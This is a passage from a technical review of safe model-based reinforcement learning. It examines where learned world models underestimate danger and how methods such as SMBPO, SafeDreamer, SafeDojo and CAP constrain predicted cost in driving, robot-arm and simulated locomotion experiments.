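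The second test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy pulled across the road on a cart. In each of six trials, the researchers picked five camera frames from before the dummy began to cross and five from when it was crossing. For each frame, they used the world model to choose between driving on and braking, and counted the choice as correct if it matched what the human driver did.

Vista's predictions led to the correct choice in every frame before the crossing, but in only 9 of the 30 frames during it. In the other 21, the system chose to drive on towards the dummy. In one of these frames, driving on scored 0.75 and braking 0.59, because the van never got closer to the dummy in Vista's video. With the neutral model's video of the same moment, driving on scored 0.06 and braking 0.98. The neutral model's predictions led to braking in all 30 frames during the crossing. They also led to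 braking too early in three frames, each the last before the dummy moved.

This is the most direct evidence that a world model can make a dangerous action look safe and that a selection procedure will then choose it. It also fits the claim that such a system can appear competent, since tests of Vista only before the crossings would have found no mistakes. But the sample is small, and frames from the same trial are closely related. The human driver stayed in control throughout, at about 2 to 4 metres per second. The neutral model couldn't have driven the van because it took about 23 seconds to generate each video.

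The tests also didn't involve a constrained agent, because the scoring formula combines safety with progress and comfort and sets no separate cost limit. The selection procedure compared only two candidate paths, so it had far less opportunity to exploit model errors than a planner that searches through hundreds.

### Dangers that the sensors do not show

A model can also mispredict danger because its sensors never recorded the relevant facts. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. The default policy left the pan in place. A latent safety filter, which uses a world model to judge the next action and can replace it with a safer one, was supposed to lift the pan in time.

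The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it used both an infrared and a colour camera, but failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials when it used only the colour camera.

But the colour-only model's errors were mostly false predictions of overheating. When Kim and colleagues tested it on held-out recordings, it wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of samples and safety in 1.8%. In one recording, the robot lifted the pan and the wax stayed safe, but the model predicted that lifting it would lead to overheating. A filter that relies on such a model may not rate lifting the pan as safer than leaving it, which could explain why the filter so often left the pan on the heat. A pessimistic error about a safe action could therefore lead to a violation, just as an optimistic error about a dangerous action can.

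A second experiment produced optimistic errors. The robot had to tilt an opaque bottle, which could be empty or full of rice, without spilling. The world model's training data contained 650 tilting and pouring motions, half of them with an empty bottle. Kim and colleagues then ran 50 trials with a full bottle. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once. Every test bottle was full, so even a colour-only model that had correctly learned the average risk in its training data would have predicted too few spills.

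These errors arise because colour video reveals little about the temperature of the wax or the contents of the bottle, not from the causes in the mathematical section (too few data, abrupt contact or changed dynamics). More colour video wouldn't help much. Kim and colleagues estimated that a colour image removed only about 22% of the uncertainty over whether the wax was currently too hot, compared with 80% for an infrared image. Yet a simple classifier using the colour images was right 87% of the time, mainly because most of the recorded moments were safe.

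For the wax task, they propose using the infrared camera only during training, so that the model learns which visible signs go with high temperatures. They report that their remedies made the robot safer when it used only a colour camera, but also more cautious.

### Do errors concentrate where data are scarce?

The driving study attributes the missed crashes to a shortage of accident data. A broader version of this explanation comes from Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, who argue that world models fail mainly where their training data are thin. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games, and sorted its failures by the part of the model responsible:

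- The model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, it may reconstruct the walls of a different maze from its training data.
- The prediction barely depends on the action. The researchers detect this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the error grows. The driving models that left the specified path failed in a similar way.
- The predicted scene drifts into something impossible. In the game Pong, for instance, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

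Hansen and Wang compute three signals from the model itself to locate such failures without knowing the true outcome. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when they decode it into an image and encode that image again. The second is how much the prediction still shifts in the later steps of its generation. The third is how much the results differ when they generate the same prediction from several random starting points. They divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task, because fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with the actual prediction error was about 0.8 in magnitude.

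This shows that the signals track the error, but the evidence that scarce data cause it is weaker. On maps of four tasks, the first signal is highest at the edges of the region that the training data cover, but these maps show only a stand-in for the error. Hansen and Wang also tested how well different measures identify sequences in which the model failed, meaning that it did no better than repeating the last frame. Each measure's score is the probability that it ranks a failed sequence above a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Their three signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94. The amount of motion in the scene, which does not directly measure data coverage, scored 0.93. Two more direct measures of coverage did much worse. Distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.73, and the number of training frames for the task scored 0.53.

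Scarce data may still explain much of the error, because the number of frames is a crude measure of how well the data cover a situation. But these scores don't establish that coverage is the main cause. The study also didn't separate dangerous states from unusual ones, so it can't show whether, among rarely visited states, dangerous ones are harder to predict than safe ones.

Errors can also concentrate within a single image. *MEND* (2026), which proposes a way to detect and correct prediction errors in latent world models, finds that these errors become more concentrated in particular regions of the scene as they grow. An average over the whole image can therefore hide a pedestrian missing from the prediction, just as an average over a log can hide a large error on the ledge.

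### What more data changes

Hansen and Wang also tested whether extra data reduce the error. They collected 50 runs of each of ten tasks that the model had not been trained on, then continued training it on these runs and on runs from ten tasks already in its training data. They repeated this with different ways of choosing actions when collecting the runs. In one version, a planner used the first signal to choose the actions with the highest expected error.

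The table compares each model's prediction error with that of a baseline that repeats the last frame. The scale is in decibels, so +10 means a tenth of the baseline's squared error. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a planner did with each model. Random actions scored 0.118.

| Data added | Prediction gain over baseline (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Runs with no actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
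| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Actions with highest expected error | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Training on each kind of data greatly improved the model's predictions, but two kinds, including data from random actions, lowered the planner's task score. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so the small differences may be noise. Still, they suggest that lower average error does not always lead to better decisions.

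Most of the improvement came from the part of the model that encodes and reconstructs images. When Hansen and Wang held that part fixed and retrained only the dynamics on random actions, the predictions remained 11.3 decibels worse than the baseline. An apparent error in predicted motion may therefore begin as an error in perception, and training the dynamics alone for longer would barely reduce it.

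Seeking out the actions with the highest expected error is harmless in a simulator. On a real robot, it could mean deliberately driving towards the hazards that the model understands least. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose a way to correct a model without further contact with the environment. They show an evaluator two possible transitions, such as a robot stopping at a wall and a robot passing through it, and ask which is more realistic. Training then makes the preferred transition more probable under the model. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the model assigns to a sequence of transitions $\sigma$, the method treats the chance that the evaluator prefers $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ as

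$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

The evaluator has to judge whether a route is realistic, not whether it succeeds. A route through a wall may reach the goal in three steps instead of seven, so an evaluator asked which route is better might reward the error that a planner would exploit. To save effort, RENEW draws most of its comparisons from states where an ensemble of models disagrees.

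Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained models on 500 recorded transitions from mazes of four sizes. In the ten-by-ten maze, the models predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. Accuracy rose to 93.2% after 1,600 comparisons from randomly chosen states, and to 97.2% when RENEW chose the states. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, random comparisons made the model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

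These results show that comparisons can repair some errors, but the conditions were very favourable. A program with access to the true dynamics made every comparison, so there were no human mistakes. Each comparison also carries little information. In Sokoban, training a model from scratch took a million comparisons to match the error of one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. The experiments measured prediction error and ensemble disagreement, but did not test whether a planner stopped exploiting the model or broke fewer safety limits.

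The method is also better suited to obvious violations of physics, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues target, than to errors in the probability of a realistic event. Someone could easily reject a video of the delivery robot driving through a wall. But a safe crossing of the ledge and a fall both look realistic, and no one can tell from a single comparison whether the chance of falling is 0.1% or 5%.

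Some evidence directly links riskier data collection to better predictions of safety. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents a method that starts from a controller known to be safe and gradually tries others. It runs a new controller only if a cautious estimate of its probability of staying in the safe region exceeds a set threshold. In a simulated two-dimensional system, relaxing the limits on data collection reduced the error in the predicted safety probabilities. A strict limit protects the system during learning, but it can leave the model less accurate about which controllers are safe. The simulated system is much simpler than a robot with a camera, so the size of the effect may be different on such a robot.

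### The missing measurement

The most direct test of whether learned dynamics models are less accurate near unsafe states would be to plot a model's error against distance to those states in a standard safe-learning benchmark. No published study appears to do this, although a limited literature search could have missed one.

Safe-learning methods often assume a uniform bound on prediction error instead of measuring where the error is large. The safety proof in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (2023), for example, requires the error to stay below the same bound in every state. The paper acknowledges that exact error bounds are hard to obtain and suggests estimating the resulting safety margin statistically from fine-tuning data. If few of those data come from near the hazard, the estimated margin could be too small there, where the agent needs it.

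A direct test could use the Safety Gym tasks. Researchers would place the simulated robot at various distances from a hazard, try several actions from each position, and compare the predicted cost with the actual cost. They would need to record whether each prediction was too high or too low, and to include the actions that the planner prefers.

Distance from a hazard would not by itself explain why a model's errors rise. The hazard zones in Safety Gym do not change how the robot moves, so if the dynamics error rose near them, scarce data would be the likely reason. For a walking robot about to tip over, instability could raise the error even with plentiful data. Researchers could separate these explanations by training the model on more data from near the hazard and measuring how much of the extra error disappears.

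## Training experiments with agents that plan under predicted cost

In simulated environments, agents that plan under predicted cost have mostly reached low actual costs by the end of training. These results are evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that model errors near hazards will usually make such agents unsafe. They are weaker evidence of the models' accuracy, because researchers usually report the cost an agent incurred in the environment but not the cost its model predicted.

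### A heavy penalty for imagined accidents

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) starts from the premise that an agent can avoid accidents by looking a short way ahead. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is in what the paper calls an irrecoverable state, meaning that it has not hit anyone yet but every possible sequence of actions ends in a collision. The paper assumes that an accident always follows such a state within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, such as the time the car needs to brake to a halt. An agent that has an accurate model and looks at least $H^*$ steps ahead can then avoid irrecoverable states as well as accidents.

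In their method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), an engineer specifies the unsafe states. The method then changes the reward so that an agent that enters one stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. An unsafe action earns at most the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ forever. A safe action allows the agent to earn at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted totals gives the penalty that makes every safe action better than every unsafe one:

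$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ only has to exceed about 0.11 if accidents follow within 10 steps, and about 1.73 if they can take 100 steps. These thresholds are low because the agent receives the penalty at every step after an accident.

If the delivery robot's model never predicts a slip on the ledge, no imagined trajectory reaches an unsafe state, so the penalty $C$ has no effect, however large it is. The safety proof therefore requires a model that outputs a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If the worst case of at least one action is still worth as much as receiving $r_{\min}$ forever, the action with the best worst case is safe. Thomas and colleagues expect that far from the training data, the set would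 have to be so large that perhaps no action would pass this test.

The tested version is less cautious. It trains an ensemble of models and averages their predictions, because using the worst prediction made the agent explore too little. Imagined trajectories last 10 steps and start from states the agent has actually visited. Real experience makes up 10% of each training batch, so the agent also learns from accidents that its model failed to predict.

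Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation means falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four safe model-free methods with a fraction of their violations. Removing the penalty led to more violations. On the task where they varied $C$, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning. The model must therefore have predicted enough accidents to steer the policy away from many of them.

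The robots still had accidents during training, so they did not meet a limit of zero accidents. Thomas and colleagues do not report how many of these accidents their models had predicted. An accident could have happened because the model missed the danger, or because the policy had not yet learned to avoid a danger that the model predicted. The tasks are also a poor test of whether an agent can score well while behaving unsafely, because a violation ends the episode and the agent loses the remaining reward.

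### Stopping when the models disagree

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, use imagined trajectories as extra training data for an existing safe method. Their constraint starts from the current policy's cost and uses the model only to estimate how a small policy update would change it. For a new policy $\pi'$, they derive the approximate bound

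$$J_c(\pi',f^*) \lesssim J_c(\pi,f^*) + \frac{L}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L/(1-\gamma)$ is the change in cost estimated with the model. The term $\delta$ is the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's cost estimates, and $\epsilon$ combines the largest policy change with the largest model error. If the policy does not change, $\epsilon$ is zero however poor the model is.

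The safety margin is still very large, even for small updates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy change of 0.01 and a maximum model error of 0.05, the last term is about 44 times $\delta$. Zanger and colleagues therefore replace the maximum errors with averages over the states the policy visits inside the model. This makes the method practical, but a large error in a rarely visited state then has little effect on the margin.

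They cannot measure the real model error during imagined trajectories, so they estimate it from ensemble disagreement. For $M$ models with predictions $P_1, \dots, P_M$, the measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) over all pairs:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} D_{KL}\big(P_m(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_n(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

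An imagined trajectory ends once the sum of these disagreements reaches a limit, and the agent relies on a learned estimate of the cost beyond that point. An uncertainty penalty would instead increase the predicted cost in the region where the model is uncertain. If average disagreement is too high, the method also mixes more real data into the training batches.

In the simulated experiments, an ant had to stay away from walls, a cheetah had to keep its distance from a moving object, and an ant had to run in a circle without leaving a corridor. The table shows the cost, in thousands, that each method accumulated before it found a policy that met the cost limit and achieved a given return. The comparison methods are model-free. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is the method that Zanger and colleagues extend, and the other two adjust a weight on cost during training.

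| Task | With learned model | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Cheetah and moving object | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Ant in a corridor | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

The model-based agent incurred far less total cost because it needed far fewer real training steps. It ended with safe policies, but during training it stayed within the cost limit slightly less consistently than the safe model-free methods. Zanger and colleagues attribute the lapses to poor early estimates of which actions were better than average. They did not test whether the model had underestimated danger.

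In some cases the agent also achieved higher final returns than the model-free methods. Zanger and colleagues suspect that temporary violations may have helped it explore. The agent may therefore have gained reward while exceeding its cost limit, but the excess was temporary and may have been unrelated to optimistic predictions.

When a fixed schedule of trajectory lengths replaced the disagreement rule, the agent earned lower returns and adhered less well to the limit. Its learned value estimates also often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The disagreement rule may therefore help by keeping those estimates stable as well as by excluding bad predictions. The method did poorly in preliminary Safety Gym tests. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to incomplete observations and strong correlations between state variables.

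### Constrained search in a latent world model

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, train agents that see through a camera. Their latent world model predicts the reward and the cost as well as the next state. One version of the agent searches for plans much as the Safety Gym planner of Liu and colleagues does, but it looks 15 steps ahead instead of eight and scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode:

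$$\hat J_c = \frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \hat c_t,$$

where $H$ is the number of planned steps, $L$ is the length of the episode and $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$. With the usual limit of 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a plan passes only if its predicted cost over the 15 steps totals less than about 0.03.

A danger may lie more than fifteen steps ahead, so another version also subtracts a weighted estimate of long-term cost from each plan's score. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the cost of the agent's real episodes exceeds the limit. A version called BSRP-Lag instead trains a policy on imagined trajectories, so it doesn't need to search before each action. Because its multiplier depends on predicted cost, BSRP-Lag is the most direct test of whether a policy trained against a model's cost predictions is safe in the environment.

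On five camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark similar to Safety Gym, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based safe agent, with 94.3% less cost. Its final costs were close to zero. An agent could also reach zero cost by standing still, but the high reward shows that BSRP-Lag was doing the tasks. On two of the tasks, SafeDreamer earned as much reward as DreamerV3, the unconstrained agent it is based on.

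Huang and colleagues also compared the two agents on two racing tasks. In Car-Racing, the agent receives a cost of 1 for each step in which a wheel skids. In FormulaOne, the agent has to avoid barriers and fences.

| Task | Agent | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3, no cost limit | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |
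| FormulaOne | DreamerV3, no cost limit | 32.2 | 56.36 |

These results are substantial evidence that agents with learned models can meet strict limits in practice. They don't establish that the models predicted danger accurately, because Huang and colleagues do not compare predicted cost with realised cost.

They chose a limit of 2 instead of zero because learned cost estimates may be slightly above zero even in completely safe states, in which case no plan could meet a limit of zero. That error would be pessimistic, but a model that slightly overestimates cost in safe states could still badly underestimate it near a hazard.

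Not every cost was close to zero. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test runs with an average cost of 2.2, where each unit is a step spent in a collision or off the road. If the limit was 2, as in the other camera-based tasks, the agent slightly exceeded it.

Huang and colleagues also tested a worse world model by removing the training requirement that it reconstruct the camera image from the latent state. The agent's reward then rose more slowly, and its cost did not fall. This fits the claim that an agent with a poor model can make progress on its task while remaining unsafe. But removing the requirement may have damaged the agent's perception and cost predictions as well as its predictions of movement, so the result does not show that errors in the learned dynamics were the cause.

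### Training a robot inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. The policy is trained inside a video generator that predicts the result of eight control steps at a time. A classifier detects whether the predicted frames show a completed task. A separate network, the safety head, estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of an imagined trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit is 0.2.

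The researchers trained the video model and safety head for each group of four tasks on 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of which contained collisions. Dangerous outcomes were therefore common in the training data, so the experiment does not test what happens when they are rare.

Across 16 simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, the trained policies completed 64.5% of all episodes and completed 53.25% safely, meaning without a collision. The comparison method with the highest safe completion rate used no learned model. It completed 54.25% of all episodes and 45% safely. When obstacles were in positions not used in training, the two methods had nearly the same safe completion rate, at 49.62% for the trained policies and 49.50% for the comparison method.

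On real robot arms, SafeDojo completed the task in 76% of 50 trials, and in 70% of trials it did so without touching the obstacle. WoVR, which also trains inside a world model but has no safety constraint, completed the task in 66% of trials but in only 22% without contact. Two-thirds of its successes therefore involved touching the obstacle. This supports the claim that task success can hide unsafe behaviour. It does not show that model error caused the contacts, since WoVR's training did not penalise them.

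Of the four studies, only *SafeDojo* reports a predicted cost. At the chosen point in training, this cost was 0.101, about half the limit. The researchers caution that this does not establish that the robot meets the real constraint. The figure appears to come from a simulated task in which the policy hit an obstacle in 28% of episodes.

These two numbers are not directly comparable. One step of contact with probability 1 adds 1/16, or about 0.06, to an episode's cost, while a contact lasting 16 steps or more gives the maximum cost of 1. The collision rate could therefore correspond to a real cost above or below the limit, depending on how long the contacts lasted. Applying the same formula to the recorded contacts would give a comparable number.

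The researchers also tested the safety head on imagined inputs generated from data it had not trained on. Its area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks an unsafe step above a safe one, was between 91% and 97%. This is a good result, but the metric measures ranking rather than the size of the predictions. Halving every predicted probability would halve the predicted cost without changing the score. The optimised policy may also favour actions on which the safety head is less accurate than on the test data.

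### Agreement on return and agreement on cost

Janner and colleagues checked for model exploitation on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by comparing predicted and actual return. They found little sign of it when imagined trajectories were short, and they conclude that short trajectories combined with an ensemble are enough to prevent it.

Their theory gives a reason to keep trajectories short. If each one starts from a real state and lasts $k$ steps, their bound on how far the real return can fall below the estimated return simplifies to

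$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the change in policy and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the new policy. After $k$ imagined steps, one more step improves the bound only if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a model error equal to 90% of the policy change, the best length is about 11 steps. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the bound favours not using the model at all.

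However, a model can predict return accurately and still be badly wrong about cost. In Car-Racing, DreamerV3 skidded for about 580 steps per episode and SafeDreamer for almost none, yet their rewards differed by less than 2%. A model that failed to predict skids could therefore have predicted return almost perfectly.

Return is a better indicator of safety on Hopper because a fall ends the episode, but rare falls still have little effect on the average. If one episode in a hundred ended halfway through, the average return would drop by only about 0.5%, which could easily be missed when comparing returns.

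Short trajectories also leave more of the prediction to a learned value function, which estimates all the reward that follows the last imagined step. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) plan only three steps ahead and then use such a function. They cite evidence that TD-MPC2, one of the agents they build on, overestimates these values, and they add a term that discourages plans on which several value estimates disagree. A short horizon can therefore limit errors in the dynamics model but still leave the planner with an optimistic forecast. A safety planner could likewise underestimate future cost, and a check on reward values would not detect this.

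### Other causes of violations

An agent can violate safety limits even when its model is accurate, so the number of violations does not measure the model's accuracy. In the SafeDreamer experiments, Huang and colleagues gave one planner the exact simulator instead of a learned model, and it still struggled to stay safe on a task with moving obstacles. They attribute this to the planner's short horizon and its lack of any estimate of cost beyond that horizon.

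The optimiser's settings can have a similarly large effect, and an unsuitable weight on safety could make a good model look unsafe. On one SafeDojo task where only the initial value of this weight varied, safe completion rose from 38% at 0.1 to 58% at 0.2, but fell to 26% at 0.6.

Exploration also raises the violation count. SMBPO starts with random actions, and its totals include every violation during training. An agent has to try some actions before it can learn what they do, so early violations do not show that its final model is inaccurate. SafeDreamer's final costs are easier to interpret because the researchers stopped updating the networks during evaluation.

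A faulty cost predictor is another possible cause. SafeDreamer's cost fell faster when the researchers gave unsafe examples more weight in training its cost predictor. They suspect that the predictor had learned slowly because costs were rare in the data. SMBPO avoids this problem because the engineer specifies the unsafe states in advance.

A low violation count is equally ambiguous, because the agent may have an accurate model or may overestimate danger and stay far from hazards. Feedback from the environment can also compensate for an optimistic model. In the version of SafeDreamer whose safety weight depends on real costs, a model that underestimates danger would lead to more violations, which would raise the weight and make the agent more cautious. The final policy could then be safe even though the predicted costs remained too low.

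### An experiment to separate the causes

A suitable experiment would freeze the agent at several points in training, turn off exploration and run the same policy both inside its model and in the simulator. Both runs would start from the same states. Let $J_c$ be the cost under the true cost function $c$ and $J_{\hat c}$ the cost under the learned one. The gap between realised and predicted cost then splits exactly into two parts:

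$$J_c(\pi,f^*) - J_{\hat c}(\pi,\hat f) = \underbrace{J_c(\pi,f^*) - J_c(\pi,\hat f)}_{\text{dynamics error}} + \underbrace{J_c(\pi,\hat f) - J_{\hat c}(\pi,\hat f)}_{\text{cost predictor error}}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts 0.4 falls per 100 trips, but the robot actually falls 5 times per 100. If researchers apply the true definition of a fall to the imagined trips and count 1 fall per 100, the dynamics error accounts for 4 of the 4.6 missing falls and the cost predictor for the other 0.6. This calculation is easiest for models that predict positions and speeds. For a latent world model, researchers would first have to recover the robot's position from the imagined state.

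To test the planner, researchers can give it the true dynamics and the true cost function while keeping its horizon and the number of plans it considers the same. If the robot then falls less than once per 100 trips, the limit in the example, the learned predictions caused the violation. If it still falls 4 times per 100, the planner would break the limit even with a perfect model. For an agent that trains a policy on imagined trajectories, the equivalent test is to retrain the policy in the exact simulator with the same number of updates.

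The researchers should also check whether the planner tends to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates. At each decision, they could run the chosen plan and a random sample of the other plans that passed the safety check, resetting the simulator to the same state before each run. The planner has this bias if the model underestimates cost by more for the chosen plans than for the others. Recording predicted and actual reward in the same trials would show whether the problem could be detected from the return alone.

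Estimating the risk of a rare accident takes many trials. If the robot's true risk of falling were 5% per trip, an estimate from 1,000 trips would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of it. Repeating the measurements during training would show whether the model corrects its optimistic errors as the robot gathers data or still makes them after the robot has learned its task.

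## Experiments that penalise model uncertainty

If adding an uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost reduces an agent's violations, model errors probably caused some of them. On one simulated task, a planner that used its model's predictions without a penalty broke the cost limit in 80 of 100 training episodes, and an adaptive penalty cut this to fewer than two. But a penalty also makes an agent more cautious in general, which can reduce violations not caused by model error.

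### A cost limit with a penalty

Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), the method that Ma and colleagues derive from their cost simulation lemma, adds an estimate of the model's error to the cost of every step. Suppose $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the dynamics error $d_{\mathcal F}$ in every state and action. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

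$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\hat f}^\pi(s,a)\,\big(c(s,a)+\gamma\beta\,u(s,a)\big)\;\le\; d.$$

By the lemma, the left side is at least as large as the realised cost, so any policy that meets this stricter limit inside the model also meets the original limit in the real world.

The agent doesn't know the true error, but it can bound it if there are few enough states and actions to count. The more often it has tried an action in a state, the closer the recorded frequencies of the next states are to the true probabilities. Ma and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

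$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. To cover all $K$ policies that the agent uses during training, they multiply the number inside the logarithm by $K$. This costs little. For 30 policies in a world with 64 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, it raises the penalty by about 16%.

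The penalty is far too large to use. In that same world, with $\gamma=0.99$ and costs between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is 100, and the agent would have to try every action in every state about 78 million times before the penalty fell to 0.1 per step. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty this large may leave no policy that meets the limit. In practice they use $u(s,a)=\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ with an adjustable weight $\kappa$. The agent still becomes less cautious as data accumulate, but the theorem applies only if $\kappa$ is large enough, which in the example means at least 8.9.

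### Adjusting the penalty after each episode

CAP sets $\kappa$ by trial and error. After each episode it compares the realised cost with the limit and applies the update

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi,f^*)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose $\kappa=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and the limit is 152. An episode with a cost of 162 raises $\kappa$ to $1+0.1\times 10=2$. If the next episode costs 147, $\kappa$ falls to 1.5. In the larger experiments, Ma and colleagues applied the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so the first change would have been about 0.1 whatever the size of the excess.

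For the delivery robot, whose limit is one fall per hundred trips, a fall raises $\kappa$ by 0.099 and a safe trip lowers it by 0.001. One fall therefore has the same effect as 99 safe trips in the other direction. More generally, adding up the updates over $T$ episodes gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_c(\pi_t,f^*)\;\le\; d+\frac{\kappa_T-\kappa_0}{\alpha T},$$

so if $\kappa$ stays bounded, the average cost ends up at or below the limit. This is a weaker property than the original guarantee, because the rule reacts only after a costly episode and allows later episodes to use up any slack. When the limit is zero, the realised cost can never be below it, so $\kappa$ can only rise.

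The rule also responds to every cause of violations, including a short planning horizon or a poor cost predictor. A larger $\kappa$ helps only if $u$ is positive where the model is wrong. If the robot's model is wrong about the ledge but $u$ is zero there, each fall raises $\kappa$ and makes the robot more cautious in unfamiliar places, but not at the ledge.

### The planner

For small problems, linear programming can find the exact best policy under the limit on penalised cost. For larger problems, CAP uses the constrained cross-entropy method, which is much like the search Liu and colleagues use in Safety Gym but applies the limit to the penalised cost. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, it looks 30 steps ahead instead of eight and runs five rounds of 500 candidate sequences. If at least 50 sequences in a round meet the limit, it keeps the 50 of those with the highest reward. Otherwise,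 it keeps the 50 with the lowest penalised cost. It then fits a normal distribution to the kept sequences and draws the next round from it.

The planner outputs the mean of the final distribution, which may not be a sequence it has checked. If half of the surviving plans pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. More rounds usually narrow the distribution around one kind of plan, but an agent with a perfect model could still violate a limit this way.

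The agent cannot count visits when states are continuous, so CAP needs another measure of uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, five networks each predict a distribution over the next state, and $u$ is the largest spread that any of them predicts. On Car-Racing, where the agent sees the track from above, $u$ is the variance across the predictions of five small networks.

### Random gridworlds

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, where each move had a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. In each of 30 rounds, the agent collected 500 transitions, refitted its model and solved for a new policy. A round counted as a violation if its policy's true cost was above the limit of 0.1.

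| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | Final return | Final cost | Violations in 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive (CAP) | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0.0 |

This experiment is the study's clearest evidence that model error causes violations. The agent solved its planning problem exactly, so its learned model was the main difference between it and an agent that always meets the limit. Violations also fell steadily as the fixed penalty grew. CAP avoided violations, and its return was only about 1% lower than the unpenalised agent's.

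The errors behind these violations may have been small. When a limit restricts the agent, the best policy usually has a predicted cost exactly at the limit, so even a tiny underestimate of the cost causes a violation. The unpenalised agent's average cost was below 0.1 at the end of training. Costly states were also common, since the costs came from a distribution with a mean of 0.25 per step. Model errors can therefore cause violations even if the agent has seen many costly states.

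CAP had two advantages that a real robot would lack. Its update used the exact expected cost of each policy instead of the cost of a single episode, and it chose its first $\kappa$ by starting from a large value and halving it until some policy met the limit. The count of zero also appears to leave out the first policy. CAP's first-round return was above that of the best safe policy, which Ma and colleagues explain by saying that the first policy may break the limit.

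### HalfCheetah and Car-Racing

On HalfCheetah, the robot earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost for speed. The limit of 152 is half the speed of an expert agent trained without a limit. On Car-Racing, each step with a skidding wheel adds a cost of 1, and the limit is zero. The table shows results after 100 episodes of HalfCheetah and 200 of Car-Racing. Returns and costs are averages over the last ten episodes, and violations are the number of training episodes that exceeded the limit.

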